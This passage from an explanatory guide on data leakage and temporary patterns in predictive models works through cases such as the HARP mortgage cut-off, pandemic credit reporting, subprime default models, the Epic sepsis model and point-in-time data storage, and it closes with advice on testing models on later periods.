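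Each contract appeared once in the data. The features described cancelled contracts on the day of cancellation and all other contracts about six months before the data was extracted. The most important features, such as how a client's broker behaved just before a cancellation, changed over time. The model had therefore learned to recognise contracts on the day they ended, which is too late to be useful.

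Dinkelmann had compared the features in the two datasets one by one and found no worrying differences. The eventual solution was to include every contract at many dates, each time labelled with whether the client cancelled within the next month. Results were then modest but consistent between test and live data.

This is one practitioner's account. The problem was closer to leakage than to a temporary pattern, and it was not caused by a contract clause. A register would still have helped, because its entry for the row date would have had to state two rules, one for cancelled contracts and one for the rest.

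### A mortgage programme with a cut-off date

The US Home Affordable Refinance Program (HARP) created a true contractual artefact on a national scale. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy or guarantee mortgages, normally required extra insurance on loans of more than 80% of a home's value. After house prices fell in the late 2000s, millions of borrowers owed more than that and could not easily refinance, which means replacing a mortgage with a new one, usually at a lower interest rate. HARP, which began in April 2009, let them refinance if they were up to date with their payments. Unlike pandemic payment relief, it did not change what a recorded payment meant.

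A loan qualified only if one of the two companies had guaranteed it before June 1, 2009. The government never gave an official reason for the date. Abel and Fuster (2018), in *How Do Mortgage Refinances Affect Debt, Default, and Spending?*, used the cut-off to compare borrowers who were otherwise much alike. Their sample was 220,160 people who had taken out mortgages between January and June 2009 and who, in March 2010, were up to date with payments and owed more than 80% of their home's value. The companies typically took about a month to guarantee a new loan, so some of these loans made the cut-off and others missed it.

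The two groups had similar credit scores, interest rates and debts, but by mid-2013 the eligible borrowers were about 30 percentage points more likely to have refinanced. Because the date was arbitrary, no lasting difference between the borrowers could explain such a gap. That made the date useful to the economists, and it also makes the gap a clear example of a temporary pattern.

The date could have helped a model considerably in predicting refinancing. About 44% of the whole sample refinanced at some point. If two groups of equal size, split by date, had refinancing rates of 59% and 29%, the date alone would predict refinancing with an AUC of about 0.65. Abel and Fuster estimate that refinancing cut the monthly risk of default by about 40%, so the date might also have helped a model predict missed payments, though to a lesser degree.

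The pattern was strong for only a small part of the programme's life. The gap between the groups was small until late 2011, when interest rates fell and more people refinanced. It stopped growing in mid-2013, when rates rose again. FHFA's *Refinance Report October 2018* (2018), from the agency that regulates the two companies, shows the same rise and fall. Borrowers refinanced about 319,000 loans through HARP in the third quarter of 2012, 77,000 in the first quarter of 2014 and 507 in October 2018. Years before the programme closed, a model trained on data from 2012 would have lost most of the benefit it got from the date. The dates in a register therefore show when a pattern can exist, but not how strong it is at any given time.

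The rules also kept changing. Announcements by FHFA (2010), FHFA (2011), Fannie Mae (2013) and FHFA (2017), together with the October 2018 report, give this sequence:

| Announced | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2010 | End date moves from June 2010 to June 30, 2011 |
| March 2011 | End date moves to June 30, 2012; Fannie Mae brings its eligibility date into line with the May 2009 cut-off |
| October 2011 | End date moves to December 31, 2013; the upper limit on loan size, then 125% of the home's value, goes |
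| By the end of 2013 | End date moves to December 31, 2015 |
| October 2013 | Fannie Mae applies the May 31, 2009 cut-off to the date on the mortgage, not the date it acquired the loan |
| May 2015 | End date moves to December 31, 2016 |
| August 2016 | End date moves to September 30, 2017 |
| August 2017 | End date moves to December 31, 2018 |

The end date moved seven times. A team that had recorded the original date in a register in 2009 and never checked it again would have been wrong by more than eight years.

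The October 2013 change is easier to miss because the cut-off date stayed at May 31, 2009 while the event it applied to changed. According to Mortgage News Daily's *Fannie and Freddie Announce Expanded HARP Eligibility Dates*, loans that closed by April 2009 had generally reached the two companies in time, but some that closed in May had not. A borrower who signed in mid-May 2009, and whose loan one of the companies acquired in June, was excluded in 2012 but eligible by the end of 2013.

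Later summaries can omit such a change. Fannie Mae's *Refi Plus™ and HARP Performance Insights* (2019) has a table of the programme's rules before and after 2012. For both periods, it lists the requirement that the loan was originated on or before May 31, 2009. A register filled in from that table would wrongly mark some loans as eligible in 2012, the programme's busiest year. Dated announcements are a safer source because each one records the rule in force at the time.

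HARP, which has since closed, required an early origination date. Its successor, a refinancing option for loans that are large relative to the home's value, accepts only mortgages originated on or after October 1, 2017, so an early date now disqualifies a loan.

The column for the loan's owner carried the pattern as well as the date. HARP excluded loans that private investors owned or the original lender kept, and borrowers had little say in who owned their loan. Letdin and McCollum (2019), in *Harping on about HARP*, matched 350,249 privately owned loans with the same number of Freddie Mac loans that had similar credit scores, interest rates and locations. After HARP began, borrowers with privately owned loans were about 0.77 percentage points less likely each month to pay off their mortgage early, including by refinancing. This evidence is weaker than the comparison around the cut-off,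 because the two kinds of loan may have differed in ways the matching missed. It still suggests that dropping the date would not have been enough, since a model could have recovered part of the pattern from the loan's owner.

A new rule can also change the meaning of an existing column. *Do Large-Scale Refinancing Programs Reduce Mortgage Defaults?*, a working paper by Ehrlich and Perry (2015), studies the Federal Housing Administration's 2012 cut to refinancing fees on the mortgages it insures. The cut applied only to loans that borrowers had obtained before a retroactive deadline. Nobody could have entered that deadline in a register when the loans were new, so the register needs to be reviewed whenever a new rule refers to an old date.

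These studies measure what the programmes did for borrowers. None documents a predictive model that failed because it had learned a cut-off date, so the HARP date is only a possible example of this problem.

### Mechanisms and event labels

Once a team has traced a column to a contract or an event, it has to judge whether any of the column's relation to the outcome will recur. Part of it may come from a reusable *mechanism*, in which the terms change what people can do or what it costs them, and would do the same for anyone else under those terms. For example, when a minimum term ends, the exit fee disappears and leaving becomes cheaper. An *event label*, such as a promotion code, only identifies the people who took part in one event.

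The phone company's contract code reflects both a contract term and a past event. It marks customers whose minimum term is about to end and people who were offered a discount after a network failure. One way to separate the two is to try to describe each relation without names or dates. "Customers leave more often when their exit fee ends" could apply to someone who joins in 2030, whereas "Customers with the network-failure code leave more often" cannot apply to anyone who joined after March 2023.

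The company can also look for the same effect in other contracts. Suppose that 3,000 of the 90,000 customers without the code reached the end of an ordinary 24-month contract in the training period, and that 750 of them (25%) left. Of the other 87,000 customers, 3,750 (4.3%) left. The rate of leaving was therefore about 21 percentage points higher among customers whose ordinary contract had ended. Among customers with the code, it was 40%, another 15 points higher.

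The company can expect roughly the same 21 points whenever a batch of contracts ends. It has no similar reason to expect the other 15 points again, because they reflect the network failure, the discount or the kind of customer who accepted it. The split is only approximate, since people who choose an ordinary contract may differ in other ways. If customers had not become more likely to leave when ordinary contracts ended, the team should have treated the whole gap as specific to the event.

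Gazelle's promotions would have allowed a similar comparison. MARCH1 and FRIEND both gave $10 off, but the shop used them for different purposes. If customers with either code tended to buy socks, the likely reason would be the size of the discount, and the pattern should return with the next $10 coupon. If only customers with one of the codes did, the more likely reason would be who received that code. Brodley and Kohavi add that coupon users bought less even before the discount was subtracted, so the discount does not explain all of their low spending.

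In HARP, the mechanism is that many borrowers will refinance if the rules allow it and it would save them money. May 31, 2009 is only a label for the people whom one set of rules allowed to refinance. Two columns would describe the mechanism much better, one showing whether each loan was eligible under the rules in force each month and the other showing the gap between its interest rate and the market rate. Together, they could account for the quiet years before late 2011, the October 2013 rule change and the switch to newer loans under the successor programme. Replacing the label with these columns is a later step, and it works only if someone keeps the eligibility rules up to date.

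Mechanisms can also weaken. In June 2018, FHFA still counted 38,818 eligible loans that met its test for an incentive to refinance, with interest rates at least 1.5 percentage points above the market. Borrowers refinanced only 879 loans through HARP that month. Eligible borrowers could still refinance and save money, but most of the people inclined to do so had probably refinanced years before. The same sorting effect left the phone company with its most loyal coded customers.

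## Checking what each recorded value meant and when it was known

The column register shows which rule each column is based on and when that rule applies. The team also has to check the values themselves, because a column can keep its name while the meaning of its entries changes, and staff can fill in or correct an entry long after the date it describes.

The phone company's complaints column could have both problems. Now that the count includes web chats, a count of 3 may mean less trouble than it used to. Suppose that staff who close an account search the customer's old emails and add any complaints they find. The count is then more complete for customers who left than for customers who stayed, and the company only got the higher figure after it was too late to keep the customer.

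For each column, the team can put four questions to someone who knows how the data came about:

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| What had to happen for someone to enter this value, and was that the same on every date? | One value suddenly becomes much more common, but related columns barely change |
| Who decided which cases got into the data, and what did they know that they didn't record? | Cases with the same recorded traits start to have different outcomes |
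| Did someone enter the value because they already expected the outcome? | The model does much worse on data from before staff acted |
| When did the value reach the company, and has anyone changed it since? | Two extracts of the same past month disagree |

### Loans reported as "current" during the pandemic

On a US credit report, a "current" loan is normally one whose borrower has made the payments due. Under the CARES Act, a relief law that Congress passed early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a loan could also be reported as current while its payments were paused. Homeowners with federally backed mortgages could pause payments for up to a year without penalty, an arrangement known as forbearance. Student loans held by the Department of Education went into an interest-free pause automatically.

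Lenders may ordinarily report a loan in forbearance as past due. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, explain that the CARES Act required lenders to report such loans as current. The rule expressly covered the Department of Education's student loans and other loans that were current when the pause began. In practice, it seems to have also been applied to some loans that were already past due. After the rule took effect, the loans recorded as "current" could include both those the borrower was paying and those with paused payments.

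Credit scores rose as a result. Goodman and colleagues at the Federal Reserve used a credit score from Equifax and counted anything below 620 as subprime. The share of people with subprime scores had been falling fairly steadily since the financial crisis, and it fell faster after March 2020, during a severe downturn. The gains were concentrated in the lowest-scoring quarter of borrowers. Before the pandemic, scores had risen more gradually and, if anything, less clearly in the lowest tenth.

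Within that lowest quarter, late payments fell sharply for every type of debt. They fell most for mortgages and student loans, the two types for which the law required forbearance. Total balances fell modestly, if at all, so borrowers had not simply paid off what they owed.

Some of the improvement in scores was real, because low-scoring borrowers used less of their credit card limits, which also raises a score. Income support probably helped them do so. In a 2021 post on the blog Liberty Street Economics, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that people in mortgage forbearance tended to pay down their other debts. Goodman and colleagues still conclude that forbearance largely drove the rise in scores and probably made recent payment history a less reliable sign of risk.

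A credit score is the output of a predictive model, and payment history is one of its main inputs, so the output of a model in everyday use rose largely because the meaning of an input had changed. Goodman and colleagues didn't measure how much worse the scores became at ranking borrowers by risk. The success rate of low-scoring applicants for new credit fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low, which suggests that lenders didn't take the higher scores at face value.

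For student loans the change lasted much longer. According to Liberty Street Economics, federal actions marked all past-due and defaulted federal student loans as current, and by November 2022 the reported delinquency rate was below 1%. Payments resumed in October 2023 after 43 months, but missed payments were not due to reappear on credit reports until the first half of 2025. In March 2025, New York Fed economists estimated that more than nine million borrowers would face significant drops in their credit scores when they did.

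The New York Fed's household debt reports show that the recorded share of student debt at least 90 days past due rose from under 1% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 7.7% in the first quarter of 2025 and about 10% in the second. The increase was probably mostly due to the reports including missed payments again, rather than to borrowers getting into trouble within those few months.

#### What a default model would learn

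Take an invented lender with 1,000 applicants who already have student loans. In an ordinary year, 900 of them are up to date, and 2% of those go on to default on the new loan. The other 100 are behind, and 30% of them default. During the relief, all 1,000 appear as current:

| | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, current | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Ordinary year, past due | 100 | 30 | 30% |
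| Relief years, current | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

A model trained before the relief would assign everyone a 2% risk, so it would predict 20 defaults where there are 48, even if no applicant's behaviour had changed.

The relief can also change the label. Suppose the lender wants to predict missed student loan payments. Nobody with a paused loan could miss a payment, so a model trained during the relief would predict almost no risk for people with federally held loans.

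The loan's owner would then seem to be a strong predictor. Liberty Street Economics reported in 2022 that nearly 37 million borrowers with Direct federal loans had not had to make a payment since March 2020. Another 10 million had to keep paying because they had private loans or loans from an older federal programme that commercial banks owned. Borrowers with the bank-owned federal loans struggled to pay. A model trained on both groups could have learned that bank-owned loans are risky and federally held ones are safe, although much of the difference came from a rule about who had to pay. This contractual artefact would have begun to produce misleading predictions once federal borrowers' missed payments counted again.

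The bank's economists used the same comparison to look ahead, taking the difficulties of borrowers outside the relief as a sign that Direct borrowers would fall behind once their own payments resumed. Other teams can also look at similar people whom a rule didn't cover when that rule may have changed what a column means.

The lender can also check balances. Very few Direct borrowers made voluntary payments, and their loans carried no interest, so a paused loan would show the same balance month after month. The balance of a borrower who was actually repaying would normally fall. A column for "payment due this month" would be a better check, if the lender can get one.

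The change in the data is well documented. It probably affects lenders' default models trained on the relief years, but neither the Federal Reserve's analysis nor the New York Fed's posts demonstrate this effect or describe a model that failed because of it.

### Subprime mortgages and unrecorded information

The relation between recorded values and outcomes can also change even when every entry is accurate and the reporting rules stay the same. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes a case from the US market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records.

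Lenders sold about 30% of these loans to investors in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006, according to *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), an earlier draft with detailed yearly figures. This practice is called securitisation. The researchers divide what a lender can know into hard and soft information. Hard information is easy to document, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Soft information is hard for an outsider to verify, such as a loan officer's impression that an applicant may soon lose a job.

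In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, the lender gets hard information for free but must pay to collect soft information. Paying is worthwhile if the hard information leaves the case in doubt and the lender will keep the loan, because the soft information exposes some applicants who would default. An investor who buys the loan can't verify the soft information, so the price depends only on what the lender reports. A lender who expects to sell nearly every loan therefore gains nothing from collecting soft information. Rajan and colleagues prove that lenders collect it when the share of loans sold is low enough and rely on hard information alone when that share is high enough.

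Suppose that 100 people with a credit score of 600 apply for a loan, and 20 of them would default. A lender who interviews the applicants turns down 12 of those 20 and lends to the other 88 people, of whom 8 (9%) default. A lender who looks only at the score lends to all 100, and 20% default. The score describes an applicant's past in the same way in both cases, but without interviews, the default rate among borrowers with that score is more than twice as high.

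The meaning of the interest rate changed more directly. When lenders used their own judgement, the rate they charged reflected things that no other column recorded. Rajan and colleagues found that the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio alone explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and about 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially when that score was low. By 2006, much of the rate column repeated information from those two columns. In their 2015 article, Rajan and colleagues report that the rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased.

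To see what this would do to a default model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to 267,511 loans issued from 1997 to 2000. It used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and level of documentation to predict default within 24 months. They then applied it unchanged to loans from later years. The 2009 draft by Rajan and colleagues gives these actual rates and errors, from which the predicted rates follow:

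| Loans issued in | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

For loans from 2006, borrowers defaulted at more than four times the predicted rate. This slightly understates the gap, because the data ended in May 2008, before some of those loans were 24 months old.

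The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of the home, for whom soft information should matter most. Among 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller when the credit score was about 70 points higher. As a control, the researchers used the earliest low-documentation loans to predict defaults on those issued in 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in securitisation. The average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, neither significantly different from zero.

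#### Other explanations for the errors

Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation for the model's errors. To test it, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no lender could have known when making it. Refitting alone left an error of 8.3 points for 2005 loans and 15.1 for 2006 loans. Adding house prices reduced these to 4.9 and 6.1. Falling prices therefore account for much, but not all, of the failure in those two years. They cannot explain errors on loans made just after 2000, because prices were still rising for those borrowers.

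The interest rate could also have distorted the model's predictions simply because US mortgage rates fell by about two percentage points between 2000 and 2003. The model had learned that each extra point of interest multiplied the odds of default by about 1.26 on fully documented loans, so a two-point fall would cut the predicted odds by 37%. But a borrower charged 8% in 2003 may have been as risky as one charged 10% in 2000. This could explain a good part of the errors on loans from 2002 to 2004. Refitting the model each year should reduce the problem, and the errors did shrink, though they didn't disappear. Replacing the interest rate with the gap between each loan's rate and the market rate would have been a sensible precaution.

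Fully documented loans offer a more specific test, because a lender who has checked a borrower's job, income and assets needs less soft information. With yearly refitting, the error on 2006 loans was 20.1 points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 for fully documented ones. That fits the theory, although 9.8 points is still a large error. For loans from 2001 and 2002, the two groups did not differ significantly.

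Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, dispute Rajan and colleagues' explanation, which blames private securitisation. They used mortgages of many kinds issued from 2004 to 2016, trained models on each year's loans and tested each model on the loans from every year, giving 169 combinations of training and test year. Both logistic regression and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, could be very inaccurate on loans from other years. This remained true for loans issued after 2008, when private securitisation had almost ceased.

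Kiefer and Mayock propose that models fail because of the changing relationship between what a lender sees at the start and what later happens to the borrower, for instance to the value of their home. Their results show that securitisation isn't necessary for such a failure, but not that it was harmless before 2006. House prices alone also would not explain why lenders' rates came to depend so heavily on two columns. Most likely, less careful screening added to errors that the turn in the housing market would have produced anyway.

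This is stronger evidence of model failure than the pandemic case, because the researchers measured errors on real loans. They used their own model, though it resembled commercial ones. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's also corrected one of those commercial models, raising its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%.

Other teams can use the researchers' check on interest rates. If staff set a value such as a price, a discount or a risk grade partly by judgement, the team can measure each year how accurately the other columns predict it. A sharp rise in accuracy suggests that staff have started to follow a formula and that the column no longer reflects their judgement.

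### Sepsis models and doctors' suspicions

In hospital records, a value can reflect what a doctor already believes about the outcome. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, built a widely used model to predict sepsis. Every 20 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. It alerts staff when the score exceeds a threshold the hospital has chosen.

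Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* recounts that Wong and colleagues tested the model independently in 2021 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who did.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked how much of the model's success came after doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766, or 4.9%, involved sepsis. As signs that a doctor suspected it, they took orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. They gave each stay its highest score up to a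 cut-off and then moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores used | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the last row is no better than guessing. Since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, a flagged patient was about as likely to have it as any other patient.

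The middle row shows the usual way to test such a model, using only information from before the recorded onset of sepsis. But in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one sign of treatment came before that onset. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order changes the record and may raise the model's score before the patient meets the formal definition. The model is then credited with an early warning that the doctor didn't need. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

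Doctors' orders may not explain the whole drop, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with fewer measurements. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within five hours of admission. A patient with only a few scores has fewer chances of a high one than a patient whose scores cover several days, which may be one reason the AUC fell slightly below 0.5.

The results for separate orders are also hard to interpret. The AUC was 0.53 with a cut-off before blood cultures and 0.61 with one before fluids. But doctors ordered cultures for 72% of the patients with sepsis and fluids for only 29%, so the cut-off for fluids removed less data. The difference in AUC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that cultures matter more.

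In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded that several organisations had studied the same model within other clinical routines and had published on its benefits for patients. That could be true even if Kamran and colleagues are right, because an alert can prompt a busy team to finish treatment that one doctor has started. Such an alert would not have found a patient whom everyone had missed.

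#### Later evaluations

Results for the original model have varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

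Epic has since released a second version, which performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 by the ordinary method and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers measured it against the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis. At Michigan, the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

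The definition of sepsis and the choice of cut-off time still affect the result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, excluding scores calculated after clinicians ordered blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics lowered the new version's AUC slightly under one definition and not at all under two others. Under Sepsis-3, one of those two, keeping only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75.

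The recorded time of sepsis onset can be later than the time at which clinicians would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models use as their label. A warning five hours before that point would count as early against the label, but it would come two hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started antibiotics.

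#### How this could become a temporary pattern

An order for a lactate test reflects both the patient's illness and the hospital's routine, and the routine can change. A US quality measure called SEP-1 encourages hospitals to treat sepsis early, which probably makes some orders happen earlier. Of the lactate orders that Kamran and colleagues counted, 38% came from order sets, which let a doctor request several tests at once. If a hospital added lactate to the order set for some type of routine admission, many patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis would get the test. A model that had learned to treat the order as a warning sign would raise false alarms for them.

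None of these evaluations tested for this possible failure. But they show how to look for the dependence in advance, by finding the first moment when staff acted on a suspicion and scoring the model only on what the record contained before then.

### Leakage and the moment of prediction

Kamran and colleagues call their problem "label leakage", but whether it counts as leakage depends on when the prediction has to be useful. A model that only has to be right before the formal onset can legitimately use a blood culture order, which is in the record by then. But if the model is supposed to alert a doctor who suspects nothing, the order isn't available yet, and using it in a test is leakage.

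In forecasting problems, Kaufman and colleagues rule out such inputs with a "no time machine" requirement. To enforce it, they recommend tagging each value when it is collected with the conditions under which a modeller may use it, then building the training and test data only from values whose tags allow it. Without such tags, the best warning is often a result that seems too good, such as one column that predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

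People who first write down when the prediction will be made will find many of these problems without running any tests. For the phone company, that moment is the morning when staff receive the list of customers to call. The model can't use the date of the final bill because the company doesn't know it yet. It can use the complaints count, but only as the company had it recorded that morning.

Researchers often make this mistake too. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in published work and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their online list has since grown to at least 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals include only papers that someone checked and found to have errors, so they don't show what share of all research has the problem.

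### Storing data as it was known

Trading firms have a strong reason to check this, because a strategy that looks profitable only with hindsight will lose money. In Jane Street's podcast interview *Wrestling the World into Rows* (September 2026), Eric Mannes describes how the firm handles data from outside suppliers. He helps lead the team responsible for "alternative data", which is data that doesn't come from an exchange, such as records of credit card spending.

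Suppliers often revise data they have already delivered, for example because they calculated a column wrongly or credited some card purchases to the wrong company. The corrected data are more accurate, but they can spoil a test of whether the data would have been worth buying. A trader at the time would have had the uncorrected version, so, as Mannes points out, an analyst who uses the corrected one is simulating trades based on information that wasn't yet available.

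To keep point-in-time data, Jane Street saves everything it receives along with the time of receipt. Its staff can then reconstruct what the firm knew at any past moment, even if someone has since changed the data. Some suppliers provide their own record of what they delivered and when, which Mannes welcomes, but not all do, and the firm's record doesn't depend on theirs.

The phone company could store its complaints in the same way. Each row needs the period it describes and the date when it reached the database, and a correction adds a row instead of overwriting the old one:

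| Customer | Period described | Complaints | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 days to February 1, 2025 | 0 | February 1, 2025 |
| A | 90 days to February 1, 2025 | 1 | April 12, 2025 |
| B | 90 days to February 1, 2025 | 0 | February 1, 2025 |

Customer A left in March, and the employee who closed the account found a complaint in an old email. Customer B stayed, so nobody looked for old complaints. To build a training row for February 1, the company uses the latest complaint value it had received by that date, which is 0 for both customers. A database that kept only the newest value would show 1 for A and 0 for B.

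The effect can be large. Of the customers who had not complained in the training period, 6,500 left. Suppose that staff later found a complaint from 1,000 of them:

| | Customers with a complaint | Of whom left | Leaving rate | AUC of the complaint column alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As known on February 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 0.57 |
| After the corrections | 11,000 | 3,000 | 27% | 0.63 |

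Although every correction is true, the corrections make complaints look like a better predictor than they are on the day the company needs them. A time-ordered split would not reveal this if staff had corrected the later records in the same way.

Some corrections do no harm. Ron Minsky, the interviewer, points out that a purely mechanical fix may add no information about the future. For example, if a supplier labelled a month of prices in cents as dollars, an analyst could divide them by 100. But it is hard to know which corrections are purely mechanical. If the team has recorded when it received each version, it can at least run its test on both and see whether the corrected one does suspiciously better.

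#### Stronger models and leaked information

Mannes thinks that stronger models make clean data more valuable, even though they reduce the need to design features by hand. If records of the past contain information that became known only later, these models are "much better at picking up on those effects". Language models can also bring in knowledge of later events from their own training, which is a problem when testing on later periods.

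In the phone company's data, a simple model might use a leak only if a single column contained it. A more flexible model could learn that a complaint without a matching entry in the call log almost always belongs to someone who left, because only staff closing an account add complaints that way. The flexible model would score better in the test, and the team might choose it for that reason. The pattern would be missing when the model was in use, because no customer on the morning's list has closed an account yet.

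Mannes reports experience from one firm and gives no measurements. The claim is still plausible, because a model flexible enough to find subtle genuine relations can also find subtle leaks.

#### What an archive of past values cannot settle

The date a value was received doesn't show what it measures. Mannes gives the example of estimating Walmart's sales from a panel of credit cards. If recorded spending rises, shoppers may be spending more, or the panel may have grown. Panel members may also differ from shoppers in general, since credit union customers may not spend like holders of an expensive travel card. Even if every figure is correct and on time, a model could mistake growth in the panel for growth in sales. Dividing by the number of active cards helps account for the panel's size, but not for a change in who belongs to it.

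Unusual values need the same attention. On April 20, 2020, an expiring contract for US crude oil settled below zero because demand had collapsed and storage at the delivery point was filling up. The designers of many systems had assumed that prices are always positive. A cleaning script that rejected negative prices would have deleted this correct value as an error, while a model trained on it might have made odd predictions about oil companies. Mannes isn't sure how such a model should have treated that day, but the events calendar would at least show why the price was negative.

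An organisation that has kept only the newest values can't recover the old ones, but it can start saving dated extracts now. After a few months, it can compare two extracts of the same past month, column by column. Columns that match probably aren't revised later. For a column that keeps changing, the organisation can find out how long corrections usually take and leave the column out until the archive is long enough to train on.

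The team should store the definitions with the data. An archive of US credit reports from 2021 would correctly show that lenders had reported millions of paused loans as current. A reader would need that year's reporting rules to know that many of those borrowers had stopped paying.

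## Testing on later periods and on places the model has not seen

The phone company can see from the register that the contracts behind its code will end while the model is in use, but not how much accuracy the model will then lose. To measure the loss, the team has to test the model on records from after the contracts ended, or from somewhere they never applied.

### What a random split measures

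The contract code's AUC is easy to work out by hand, because the code is a yes-or-no feature. Call the share of leavers who have the code the true-positive rate (TPR) and the share of stayers who have it the false-positive rate (FPR). Now pick one leaver and one stayer at random. The code ranks the leaver higher if only the leaver has it, which happens with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). It ranks the stayer higher with probability FPR × (1 − TPR). All other pairs are ties and count half, so the sum simplifies to:

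AUC = 0.5 + (TPR − FPR) / 2

| | Leavers with the code | Stayers with the code | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 4,000 of 8,500 (47.1%) | 6,000 of 91,500 (6.6%) | 0.70 |
| Random fifth of the same rows | 800 of 1,700 (47.1%) | 1,200 of 18,300 (6.6%) | 0.70 |
| A year later | 180 of 4,880 (3.7%) | 5,820 of 95,120 (6.1%) | 0.49 |

The middle row shows the counts expected in a random test set. The random choice of test rows would typically change the AUC by less than 0.01. Shuffling again and drawing another fifth would only give another estimate of how well the code works in those same months.

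A later test period helps only if the temporary condition has ended by then. Suppose the company had built a model a year earlier, with training data from spring 2024 and test data from autumn 2024. The discounted contracts ran until February and March 2025, so in both periods an exit fee kept customers with the code from leaving. The model would have learned that these customers were likely to stay, and the autumn data would have shown the same pattern, even though 40% of them left within 60 days a few months later.

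The company that trains on data from February 2025 also has no later records to test on when its last labels arrive in early April. The first customer list from after the last coded contract ended is dated April 1, and its labels are complete only on May 31. Until then, the team could take an older batch of contracts that ended together, train a model on the months when they ended, and test it on the following year. If that model did badly, the new one probably would too.

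### Choosing what to hold back

The simplest design is to test on a single later period, which resembles how the model will be used and gives a result that is easy to understand. But one period may have temporary conditions of its own. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, tested models of mortgage default on loans issued in 2020 and 2021. US unemployment had spiked to 14.8%, yet the default rates on those loans were 0.68% and 1.00%, close to the 0.83% to 0.89% on the training loans. House prices were booming, and pandemic payment pauses had changed how lenders recorded distress. Good results on such loans are weak evidence of how a model would perform in an ordinary recession.

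Repeated forward tests reduce this risk. The team trains on records up to January and tests on April, then trains on records up to February and tests on May, and so on. If the score drops suddenly in one month, the events calendar may show why. The drawbacks are extra computing and little training data in the early rounds.

Both designs need a gap between training and test records at least as long as the label takes to arrive. The phone company learns which customers on its March 1 list left only on April 30, so a model in use on April 1 could not have learned from that list. Tan trained on loans from 2015 and 2016 and had to leave a gap of three years. Loans from 2017 to 2019 were excluded because their outcomes ran past the spring of 2020, when the relief law took effect.

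A longer gap also shows how a model will do after some time in use. The winners of IEEE-CIS, a 2019 contest on the data-science website Kaggle to predict which online card payments were fraudulent, chose their features partly by testing across such gaps. In one test they trained on two months, skipped two and predicted the next two. In another they trained on four months, skipped one and predicted one. They described their methods on Kaggle, and the Korean blogger 김현우 (2020), in *[Kaggle] IEEE-CIS Fraud Detection 1st Solution (Disscussion)* reproduced the account.

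### Hospitals and customers held out

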